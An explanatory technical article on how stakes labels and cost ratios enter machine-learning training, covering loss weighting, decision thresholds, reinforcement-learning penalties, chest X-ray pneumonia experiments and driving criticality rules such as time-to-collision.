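# Where stakes labels come from when training weights behavior by how much is at risk

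## What a stakes label is and how it enters training

Machine-learning models learn from examples. For each example, the training procedure measures the gap between the model's output and the right answer as a number called the loss, and it adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. Every example counts equally in that average. Suppose a chatbot in training misreads two messages. It gives a recipe for six to a user who wants dinner for two, and it offers general remarks about headaches to a user who has taken a lot of painkillers and asks whether it was too many. Both errors can add the same amount to the loss, even though the second may leave someone with an untreated overdose and the first only results in too much food.

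Some training methods count errors more heavily when more is at risk. These methods need a *stakes label* for each example, which is a recorded judgement of how much harm could follow from an error in that example. A *stakes weight* is the number by which training multiplies the example's loss, sampling rate or penalty because of its label. For instance, an example labelled "severe" might get a weight of ten. Someone has to choose the weight for each label. *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (2026) uses weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in one setting, and compares them with a milder and a stronger set.

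The *label source* is whoever or whatever makes the label, and there are five candidates. For the painkiller message, the designer of the system could make every question about medicines count ten times. A rule could flag any message that contains a drug name and a quantity. Human raters could read the message and grade it. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, could learn from the raters' grades and then score the millions of messages that no rater sees. Or the model being trained could estimate how serious the message is.

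### Four ways into training

The most direct route is to multiply the loss. If example i has loss ℓᵢ and weight wᵢ, training minimises

(w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

and an example with weight 10 pulls on the model ten times as hard as one with weight 1. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, did this for language models that interpret air traffic control instructions. Forty controllers from China, Singapore and India rated how serious it is to miss or misread each type of information. The researchers turned the average ratings into weights: 1.0 for an aircraft's callsign, a runway or an altitude, 0.4 for a speed or a radio frequency, 0.2 for the name of the control unit to contact. They then used criticality weights of this kind to fine-tune a model, Qwen3-8B, and fine-tuned a second copy with the plain loss. On a score that collapses when a critical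 item is missing, the weighted version reached 0.686 and the plain one 0.515. Some of that gain is built in, since the score draws on the same ratings as the training. But a standard score that treats all items alike also rose, from 0.700 to 0.772, so the model did not buy its altitudes by getting the rest wrong.

The second route is sampling. Training can show an example five times as often instead of multiplying its loss by five. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) treats the two as alternatives, recommending weights if the learning algorithm accepts them and duplicating or deleting examples otherwise. The two methods are equivalent on average but can differ in practice. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) reports that duplicates lead models to overfit by memorising the repeated cases. One remedy is to draw each example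 once and keep it with a probability proportional to its weight. This avoids repeats but discards many low-stakes examples.

The third route is a table of error costs, filled in by the designer. With two classes it has four cells, one for each combination of prediction and truth. Elkan found an inconsistency in the table that accompanies a well-known German credit dataset, which puts the cost of refusing a bad customer at 0 and the cost of refusing a good one at 1. The two should match, because the bank lends nothing in either case and its cash flow is the same. The table's makers had measured a missed profit against one baseline and a loss against another. Costs also depend on whose position the table describes. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models on triage in Nigerian primary care, has three tables. One gives a missed emergency a penalty of 50 and a needless referral a small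 one. Another, for regions where the larger hospitals are nearly full, gives a penalty of 8 for referring a patient who could have stayed. These tables score finished models, but the same numbers could also serve as training weights.

A fixed table assigns the same stakes to every error of a given type, but the stakes often vary. In Elkan's credit-card case, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment, so each example needs its own stakes label. For a card payment, the label is the amount recorded in the transaction. In other cases the stakes aren't known in advance, and Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, concluded that costs, like probabilities, need an estimator that learns them from data.

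The fourth route is a penalty in reinforcement learning, where a model produces an answer, receives a reward, and shifts towards answers that earn more. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues proposed telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, which is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. They proposed this scoring for evaluations, but it can also serve as a training reward. Safety training can also build severity into the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, does this by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score.

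The size of a penalty in the reward formula may not affect what the model learns. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces one case of this to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with four wrong answers at −λ and four abstentions at 0, the mean is −λ/2 and the standard deviation is λ/2. The wrong answers therefore end up at −1 and the abstentions at +1, whether λ is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

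He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties, which had made training unstable. The resulting model responded to the confidence target in its prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the highest target of 90%.

### Stakes, difficulty, rarity and urgency

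Several other quantities often correlate with stakes and are easily mistaken for them. One is *difficulty*, which measures how likely a model is to fail on an example rather than how much harm the failure would do. Failing on an obscure crossword clue is harmless, while a wrong answer to "I took forty of these, is that bad?" could kill someone, even though the question is easy to understand. Some training weights use difficulty scores, including those for driving scenes discussed in a later section. Those weights track expected failure, and harm only indirectly.

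Rarity causes more confusion, because it is interchangeable with cost in the arithmetic. Ling and Sheng note that doubling the share of positive examples in the training set has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing one. When nobody knows the costs, practitioners sometimes set them from the class frequencies, giving the rarer class the higher cost. Those costs then act as stakes labels, even though nobody has judged any harm. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to spot injuries in fiction and showed it the injurious examples up to five times as often as the rest, which they said was because those examples were scarce. The training code would look identical if they had chosen the same factor of five to reflect a view about harm.

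Urgency is how soon something needs attention, which can differ from how much is at risk. A parking meter with two minutes left is urgent but trivial, while a slow-growing tumour can wait a week but may still be fatal if a doctor misses it. Hospitals record urgency routinely and harm much less often, so urgency is a tempting substitute for a stakes label.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

The *cost ratio*, r, is how many times worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. It fixes how sure one must be before acting. Let p be the probability of an emergency and let a false alarm cost 1. Doing nothing has an expected cost of r × p, and acting has an expected cost of 1 − p. Acting is cheaper when r × p exceeds 1 − p, which rearranges to:

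act when p > 1/(1+r)

The threshold is 0.5 for r = 1, 1/6 (about 0.17) for r = 5, and 1/11 (about 0.09) for r = 10. Classification software usually defaults to 0.5, which scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes as most likely not optimal for a lender with unequal costs. With a threshold below 0.5, it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. In Elkan's example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

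The reward penalty above follows the same formula. If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ points, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ), so the model should abstain once its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/(1+λ).

Weighted training produces the same decisions as lowering the cut-off. Multiplying the loss of every emergency by r raises a well-fitted model's estimate from p to rp/(rp + 1 − p). At p = 1/(1+r) the raised estimate is exactly 0.5, so the default cut-off now gives the right decisions. Doing both applies r twice, so a designer who trains with weight 5 and also lowers the cut-off to 0.17 is treating a missed emergency as 25 times as bad as a false alarm. Elkan advised learning probabilities from the unaltered training data and accounting for how bad each error is afterwards. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin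 and colleagues, 2025) found that this order also worked better for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays.

The formula also separates the probability p, which better data can correct, from the ratio r, a value judgment that data cannot settle. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, point out that two clinicians can agree on the probability of an emergency and still recommend different things because they weigh the two errors differently. A crowded city hospital and an anxious parent may have different ratios that are both defensible.

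### Measuring the labels

A label source can wrongly label high-stakes examples as ordinary (*missed stakes*) or ordinary examples as high-stakes (*false alarms*). *Recall* is the share of truly high-stakes examples that the source flags as high-stakes, and *precision* is the share of flagged examples that are truly high-stakes.

Yamin and colleagues reanalysed a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, on 576 written patient cases, of which 64 were clear emergencies. The service recognised about 48% of the emergencies (its recall), or roughly 31, and needlessly sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital, or roughly 51. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were real emergencies, was therefore about 38%. Precision depends heavily on how common emergencies are, and with the same error rates and one emergency in a hundred cases, it would drop to about 5%.

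*AUROC* measures how well a score ranks cases, regardless of the cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Yamin and colleagues asked several language models for the probability of an emergency in each case and found AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. One of the models was GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service. They attribute the service's trouble mainly to a badly placed cut-off. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency is five or ten times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies caught by roughly half, with no increase in needless referrals. The cut-off does not explain everything, because even at the same false-alarm rate the service found fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's ranking would allow. The service's exact configuration is not public.

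*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about one in five of the cases given a 20% chance should turn out to be emergencies. A score can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Halving every probability leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a case with a true probability of 0.30 is then scored 0.15 and falls below the 0.17 threshold. Applying the formula directly requires calibration, but good ranking is enough if there are correctly labelled cases on which to find a cut-off by trial.

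Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model's ratings are wrong because they are too high or too low. In a second task, Chang and colleagues had models grade the danger in 1,000 pilot readbacks, in which a pilot repeats an instruction to confirm it. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus were similarly accurate, getting 48.5% and 53.0% of the danger levels right. But GPT-4o-mini rated the danger too low in 45.9% of cases, compared with 4.9% for Qwen-Plus. If the two models were used to produce stakes labels, most of GPT-4o-mini's errors would understate the stakes and most of Qwen-Plus's would overstate them.

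### When the weights are wrong

Systematic errors in stakes labels change what the model learns, while random errors that cancel out mainly make the result vary more from one training set to the next. Suppose overdose questions deserve a weight of 10 and careless raters give them 5, 10 or 15 at random. Over many examples the average is still 10, and the target is right because it depends on the average weight for each kind of example. If the raters instead do well on formal questions but give every overdose question written in slang a weight of 1, the average for that kind of example is 1, and more data from the same raters will only train the model more firmly to treat slang as harmless.

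*Gaming* is a form of systematic error. It means changing a stakes label, or the evidence behind it, to benefit from the label rather than to make it more accurate.

Errors in yes-or-no labels do more damage than the first example suggests, because they cannot scatter evenly around the right weight. They can only lower the weight of high-stakes examples and raise the weight of ordinary ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples are high-stakes and should have weight 99, while the rest should have weight 1. If the source randomly misses one high-stakes example in ten and flags one ordinary example in a hundred, the average weight falls to 89.2 for high-stakes examples and rises to 1.98 for ordinary ones. The ratio between them drops from 99 to about 45. Nearly all of that drop comes from the false alarms, because one per cent of the 990 ordinary examples is about ten, as many as there are high-stakes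 examples in the set.

Large weights also shrink the data. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average as stable as the weighted one:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the correctly labelled set above, the weights sum to 990 + 990 = 1,980 and their squares to 990 + 98,010 = 99,000. The thousand examples therefore count like 1,980² / 99,000, or about 40, equally weighted ones. Each high-stakes example carries 5% of the total weight, so a single wrong label among them matters a good deal. Smaller weight ratios reduce the effective number of examples much less.

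| Cost ratio r | Act when the probability exceeds | Effective size of 1,000 examples, 10 of them with weight r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 872 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 597 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 40 |

The weights can also have no effect. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on cats and dogs with class weights as uneven as 256 to 1. The weights shifted the models' decisions early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted models were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. A network large enough to classify every training example correctly has no errors left to trade off. L2 regularisation, which keeps the network's parameters small, restored part of the effect, but dropout, another common regulariser, did not. A designer who sets a ratio of 99 may therefore get a different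 effective ratio, depending on when training stops.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend, also apply the word "stakes" to whole situations. Paul Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior over long periods counts. Developers can then keep collecting data and retraining, and the system will correct its mistakes before they add up to anything irreversible. His formal version bounds the total shortfall by a multiple of ρk√T, where ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision, k is the delay before retraining catches up, and T is the number of decisions. The shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. The bound is of little use if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is already large. Christiano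 adds that a low-stakes situation can still deteriorate in many small steps that no human understands.

In a high-stakes setting, a single failure may be catastrophic. Ziegler and colleagues define the goal as avoiding even one such failure in deployment while keeping average performance good. Stakes weights don't fully match this goal. Training with them still optimizes an average, which can be good even when some catastrophic failures remain, and a kind of failure that never appears in the training data gets no weight, however dangerous it is.

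Ziegler and colleagues treated any undetected injury in a story as the catastrophe. To find the missing instances, they paid contractors to write passages that fooled their classifier, then trained it on those passages. They also set the cut-off for rejecting a passage very low, at a score of about 0.2%. If the scores were calibrated, this would mean treating a missed injury as about 500 times as bad as rejecting a harmless passage. On ordinary test data, the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. Contractors using an editing tool built for the task could still find new failures, but it took them 26 minutes on average, up from 13.

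## Chest X-rays and a cost ratio set by the designer

The simplest source of stakes labels is a designer who picks one weight for each class. Every X-ray labelled as pneumonia then gets the same high weight and every other X-ray the same low one, and nobody judges how ill each patient is. A large ratio seems reasonable because a missed pneumonia can kill, while a false alarm is mostly an inconvenience. Autor and colleagues, a group of economists, took a ratio of 99 to 1 and asked whether it is better to use it in training or to train without it and adjust the predictions afterwards.

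### Where the 99 came from

The ratio originally came from a count of cases. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a network to detect pneumonia and weighted each class by the other class's share of the training data. Pneumonia appeared in a little over 1% of the images, so it got a weight of about 0.99 and everything else got about 0.01. If pneumonia had been ten times as common, the same formula would have given a ratio of roughly 7 to 1, although the disease would have been just as dangerous. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) suggest that concern about missed cases also influenced the weighting in a successor to that system. Autor and colleagues say that either class imbalance or concern about missed cases could justify their ratio.

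Under this scheme an X-ray's stakes label follows from its disease label, which is uncertain. The images come from ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays, and software extracted the labels from radiology reports. If the software missed a pneumonia, that image gets the low weight, and if it labelled a healthy chest as pneumonia, that image counts 99 times. Experts also disagree about such images. Rajpurkar and colleagues had four radiologists label 420 of them without the patients' histories, and compared each radiologist with the other three and with the network. The radiologists' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.387.

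### How a weight changes a probability

The previous section gave the formula for what a weight does to a model's estimate. It comes from the loss function. Take a group of X-rays that the model cannot tell apart, of which a share p show pneumonia, and let the model give them all the score a. Under log loss, the usual loss for classifiers, each pneumonia image adds −log a and each of the others adds −log(1 − a). With weight w on pneumonia, the average is

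−w p log a − (1 − p) log(1 − a)

The best score is the one where the slope of this expression is zero, which happens when wp/a = (1 − p)/(1 − a). Solving for a gives

a = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 1, the best score is p, the true probability. With w = 99, a probability of 0.01 becomes 0.99/(0.99 + 0.99) = 0.5, and a probability of 0.10 becomes 9.9/(9.9 + 0.9), or about 0.92. The weight multiplies the odds, so odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 1.

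A designer can get these scores by training with the weight, or by training without it and applying the formula to the finished model's probabilities. With several diseases, the formula multiplies each class's probability by its weight and divides by the sum of these products. If a network could learn the true probabilities, both methods would give identical scores, so any difference between them comes from what the network learned.

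### The experiment

Autor and colleagues kept the 91,324 images that had a single label, either one disease or "no finding", and used 70% of them for training. Roughly 190 of the 64,000 training images, or 0.3%, were labeled pneumonia. They trained a 121-layer network to tell all the classes apart, once with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1 against every other class and once with no weights. They then applied the formula to the unweighted network. They also rescaled the weights so that a network whose predictions were based only on how common each disease was would start with the same loss either way. Otherwise the weighted network might have done worse just because its training steps were too large.

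They ran each version five times, for 40 epochs (passes through the training data), and measured the weighted loss on separate test images after every epoch. The adjusted networks had the lower loss at every epoch and in every run, even though weighted training minimises exactly that loss. At their best epochs, the adjusted networks averaged 0.749 and the weighted networks 0.805, and the worst adjusted run (0.755) beat the best weighted one (0.796). Both versions did best within the first ten epochs, so a lack of training time does not explain the weighted networks' higher loss.

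Autor and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other chest conditions as the high-stakes class, and then with CIFAR, a standard collection of small everyday images. For CIFAR they used a vision transformer, a different kind of network, and emphasised the hardest class to recognise, which was cats in the ten-class version and maple trees in the hundred-class version.

| Class weighted 99 to 1 | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction |
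|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

The gains are smaller for actual decisions, because a better probability changes a diagnosis only if it crosses a cut-off. On a score that counts a correct pneumonia diagnosis 99 times as much as any other, adjusting afterwards raised the average from 0.292 to 0.309. It made no difference on average for cardiomegaly or infiltration, and for cats it raised the score from 0.988 to 0.989. The pneumonia figure is also noisy, because there were only about 55 cases in the test images if pneumonia was as rare there as in the training images.

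Designers still need to account for the stakes. For pneumonia, the unweighted network did worst of all when its predictions were left unadjusted.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by splitting a classifier's task in two. *Learning* means extracting information from the image, which determines how well the model can separate sick patients from healthy ones. *Choosing* means turning that information into a prediction, given the costs of the two errors. The network's predictions can be analysed this way even if it doesn't work in two steps. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) describe the split using the curve that plots the cases a detector catches against its false alarms. Learning determines where the curve lies, and choosing selects a point on it.

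A weight of 99 leads to the right choices because it raises the scores by the correct amount. But the same loss also determines what the network learns. Training changes the network in whatever direction reduces the loss, so a distinction that barely reduces the loss has little effect on those changes.

Suppose the network gives a group of X-rays a 50% chance of pneumonia, and a subtle feature would let it split them into equal groups at 30% and 70%. Without weights, it outputs 0.5 before it learns the feature and 0.3 or 0.7 afterwards, and its loss drops noticeably. With a weight of 99, it outputs 0.99 for the whole group before learning the feature and about 0.98 or 0.996 afterwards. If the two class weights have the same total with and without weighting, learning the feature reduces the weighted loss by about a twenty-fifth as much as the unweighted loss. Making all the weights larger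 does not help, because engineers would have to compensate with smaller training steps.

In the extreme case, where only pneumonia has any weight, the network can minimize its loss by reporting pneumonia for everyone, without learning anything from the images.

The argument is weaker for images that look healthy. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that at very low probabilities of pneumonia, the weight increases the benefit of learning. In the two-class version of their model, with a ratio of 99 and the weights scaled as above, this happens below a probability of exactly 1%. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, so a large share of the images probably fell below that point. The argument therefore best explains why a weighted network would learn less about suspicious images, though these are the ones a doctor most needs help with.

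Noise could also explain the result. The 190 or so pneumonia images carried nearly a quarter of the total weight, and by the previous section's formula the 64,000 training images were equivalent to about 3,500 equally weighted ones. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, the textbook result that unweighted estimates are often more precise. They reject it because the unweighted network should then have won even without the adjustment, and it lost. But the pattern they found could also arise if weights made the learning noisier and the scores still needed adjusting to suit the costs. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, although the practical advice is the same under both.

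### Other medical evidence

The gap was far smaller in an earlier test with only two classes, pneumonia and no pneumonia. Caplin and colleagues trained the detector with pneumonia's share of the weight set at 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99, and converted the scores so they could judge every version by every objective. On the 0.99 objective, the networks trained at 0.7 had a loss of 0.01365 and those trained at 0.99 had a loss of 0.01370, a difference of about 0.4%. The researchers still rejected, using a statistical test, the hypothesis that each version was the best for its own objective.

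Autor and colleagues infer that the harm grows with the complexity of the task. That is plausible, but the earlier study also averaged the predictions of several networks, which removes much of the noise from training, so noise could also explain the smaller gap there.

Studies of resampling have had similar results. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They first made patients with and without the outcome equally common in the training data by duplicating the rarer cases, discarding more common ones or generating synthetic cases. None of these methods improved how well the models ranked patients. The AUROC fell by 0.002, 0.004 and 0.01 respectively.

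Balancing also made the predicted risks less accurate, partly because it inflates the probabilities, as a weight does, and Andersen and colleagues did not convert them back. The unchanged ranking is more informative, because no such conversion could alter it. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, a study of simpler statistical models, found that balancing improved the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, but that moving the cut-off improved it about as much.

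### Weights that fade

Six years before Autor and colleagues, Byrd and Lipton raised a different concern about weights in deep networks: that their effect fades, as described in the previous section. Networks they trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as much as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). Removing examples from a class did have a lasting effect, so sampling and weighting are not interchangeable in such networks.

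The fading can take a long time. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four epochs, but the decisions of its most heavily weighted versions took over 100 epochs to settle. Much practical training stops well before that.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied a theory. Let the margin m measure how far an example lies on the correct side of the model's decision boundary. For an example that the model already gets right, the usual loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight gives

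w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

The weight therefore acts like a fixed reduction in the margin, about 4.6 for w = 99. This matters a great deal while margins are around 5. But if the network can classify every training example correctly, further training keeps increasing the margins, and 4.6 is negligible next to a margin of 500. Xu and colleagues proved for simple linear models that the weights then change how fast training converges but not the model it converges to. If no boundary separates the classes, the weights do affect the final model.

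The fading depends on the shape of the loss, so a different loss can prevent it. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposed a loss that decreases as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. A weight then rescales the margin by a constant factor, which matters as much at a margin of 500 as at a margin of 5.

Regularisation looks less dependable as a remedy. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of Byrd and Lipton's experiments and confirmed that the weights' influence fades, but found that L2 regularisation restored it only when the training classes were balanced, whereas designers mostly want weights when classes are imbalanced. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies a more favourable case, in which engineers retrain only a network's last layer and there are too few adjustable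 parameters to fit every example.

In the X-ray experiment, weighted and unweighted networks still differed after 40 epochs, so the effect of the weights had not faded. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers and may have helped preserve the effect. Byrd and Lipton had found that networks with batch normalisation still responded to weights after 1,000 epochs. So a designer who puts the ratio into training may find that it has no lasting effect, or that its effect lasts and makes the predictions worse.

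Weighting can still help when training is short. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40 and the common from the rare by step 150, but it told the two rare digits apart only around step 183. With weights, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70. In their mathematical model of this process, training with and without weights eventually leads to the same result.

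Adjusting the scores afterwards would not give the unweighted network this benefit. Both rare digits would get the same weight, so the adjustment could not separate them unless the network had already learned to. Autor and colleagues emphasised one class at a time, except in one X-ray run, where they weighted every class by its rarity. Adjusting afterwards also did better in that run, with a loss 3.7% lower. The early advantage of weights may therefore not hold for large pretrained networks, but the digits experiment is too small to settle this.

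*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) also defends reweighting, arguing that it brings the training objective closer to the error over the whole population. The paper adds that training long enough on the ordinary loss can sometimes make up for leaving the weights out.

### How far the finding reaches

The direct evidence covers two classification tasks, and in both the stakes depend only on the class. Pneumonia in a frail patient of 85 counts as much as a mild case in a healthy student. When stakes vary within a class, adjusting after training is harder because someone has to know the stakes of each new case when the model is used. Weighting during training requires stakes labels only for the training examples. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) multiplies each training example's loss by that example's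 own cost and keeps the usual cut-off of 0.5, on the expectation that training on the evaluation measure will improve performance on it. Autor and colleagues found that expectation to be wrong for class weights, but they did not test it for weights that vary between examples.

They did not test generative models either. A designer can multiply a classifier's short list of probabilities by costs, but a chatbot's paragraph of advice usually contains no single number to adjust. Designers can sometimes ask the model for a probability or state the cost ratio in the prompt instead, but the X-ray results don't show whether either method works better than training with weights.

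### Changing the ratio later

Where adjustment is possible, its main practical advantage is that mistakes about the stakes are easy to fix. Suppose a hospital buys a detector designed around a ratio of 99, and false alarms overwhelm its radiologists. The hospital decides that a missed case is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the detector reports plain probabilities, the hospital only has to raise the cut-off from 1% to about 4.8%. Two hospitals with different ratios can also share the same detector.

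Applying the ratio after training also makes it harder to distort unnoticed, because the hospital can see it and change it. A manufacturer that fears lawsuits over missed cases would gain from a high ratio, while the hospital would pay for the extra scans. If the manufacturer built that ratio into the training, the hospital would see only a detector that raises a lot of alarms.

A weight used in training can often be removed as well. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, reversed the formula to recover the probability from the score:

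p = a / (a + w(1 − a))

At w = 99, a score of 0.5 converts back to a probability of 0.01. For pneumonia detectors trained with ratios of 9 and 99, the probabilities recovered this way closely matched the observed rates of pneumonia, with no retraining.

The conversion works only if the weight is known and the scores follow the formula, which they may not in a poorly fitted model. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which standard recalibration could not fully repair models trained on rebalanced data. The conversion also leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it cannot restore a distinction that the network failed to learn because of the weights.

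## Driving rules that mark a moment as critical

The weight on pneumonia was the same for every patient with the disease. A self-driving car needs finer labels, because the same pedestrian can be safe at one moment and in mortal danger two seconds later. Driving logs contain too many moments for people to grade one by one, so engineers often use a rule, a formula that calculates a number for how critical a situation is from the positions and speeds of road users. Once someone has written the formula, labelling another million moments takes almost no extra effort.

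### Time-to-collision

The best-known rule is *time-to-collision* (TTC), which goes back to 1972. It divides the gap between two road users by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car travels at 20 metres per second and a lorry 30 metres ahead travels at 10, the gap closes at 10 metres per second and the TTC is 3 seconds. The designer picks a cut-off, often a few seconds, and the rule labels every moment with a lower TTC as critical.

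The time-to-collision (TTC) calculation assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and direction. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, 20 metres ahead of a car doing 10 metres per second, and is about to step out without looking. The car will reach her in two seconds, but because she is standing still beside its path, the calculation predicts no collision and the TTC is infinite. The rule rates her the same as someone walking away down a side street. The TTC drops below two seconds only when she starts to move into the lane, and by then it may be too late to brake.

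Time to collision (TTC) measures how soon a collision would happen, not how much harm it would do. A car rolling at 1 metre per second towards a bollard 1 metre away has a TTC of 1 second, and so does a car doing 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 30 metres away. If the two cars weigh the same, the second has 900 times as much kinetic energy. TTC is therefore closer to a measure of urgency than of stakes. It also requires objects with clear edges and speeds. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, gives a flock of birds as a case where TTC is hard to measure.

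The simplest way to turn a time to collision (TTC) into a stakes weight is to invert it. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) trains a network to estimate TTC and multiplies each example's loss by 1/TTC³. An error about a collision 1 second away counts 27 times as much as the same error at 3 seconds, and 1,000 times as much as at 10 seconds. An infinite TTC would get a weight of zero. The paper rejects weighting by rarity because that would have emphasised very long times, which were rare in the data but unimportant.

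### Distance and reach

Other rules use distance. The simplest one flags anything closer than the car's braking distance. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) sets separate safe gaps lengthwise and sideways, and for different directions of travel. If a car follows another closely at the same speed, the time to collision (TTC) is infinite, but RSS can still flag the gap as too short.

A third family of rules is based on where a road user could get to. Someone who can walk at 2.8 metres per second could be anywhere within 8.4 metres after three seconds. If that circle overlaps the area the car could occupy, the rule flags the pedestrian, even one who is standing still. It therefore flags the woman at the kerb, along with most other people on that stretch of pavement.

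Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, trained pedestrian detectors by weighting each pedestrian by how critical the situation was. They first computed the earliest time at which the area the car could reach might overlap with the area the pedestrian could reach. A slow car can reach only a small area, so people right beside it counted as uncritical under this rule. The researchers therefore combined this time with distance in a score κ between 0 and 1, with two-thirds of the weight on time and one-third on distance.

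Many detectors are trained with the *focal loss*, which multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the detector gives to the right answer. Examples the detector already handles well therefore contribute little to training. Lyssenko and colleagues used the score, κ, to change the exponent to 2 − κ. For a pedestrian with κ = 1, this makes the loss 1/(1 − p) times as large as before, which is 5 times at p = 0.8 but only 1.1 times at p = 0.1. The stakes label thus raises the loss by the smallest factor for pedestrians the detector misses almost entirely, although their loss is already large.

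The share of critical pedestrians detected rose from 0.881 to 0.906 for one detector and from 0.918 to 0.950 for another. The test images contained only 159 such pedestrians, so the gains amount to about four more people for the first detector and five for the second. Weighting by distance alone also reached 0.906 and 0.950, but produced more false detections overall.

### Checking the rules on simulated accidents

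Measuring how often such rules are right requires knowing which road users were really critical. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) used DeepAccident, a set of simulated crashes modelled on American accident reports. Records of real accidents weren't suitable because they rarely contain the speeds and dimensions of everyone involved. DeepAccident gave them 161,744 frames and about 5.5 million labelled objects.

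The field has no standard definition of a critical road user, so the researchers had to make their own reference labels, using two methods. One labels an object critical if it counts as critical under all three existing rules: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a time to collision (TTC) below 3 seconds, and a crash index that combines TTC with the severity of the possible collision. The other labels an object critical if it could reach the path the car actually takes over the next few seconds. Pedestrians can turn in any direction, so the area each could reach is a circle whose radius is their speed multiplied by the time.

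On pedestrians, TTC had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.03. Nearly every pedestrian it flagged counted as critical, but it found only 3% of the critical ones. *Time-to-accident*, the time from the start of an evasive maneuver to the collision, had a precision of 0.09 and a recall of 0.97. RSS had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.28, and a new rule that Gamerdinger and colleagues designed for pedestrians had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.45.

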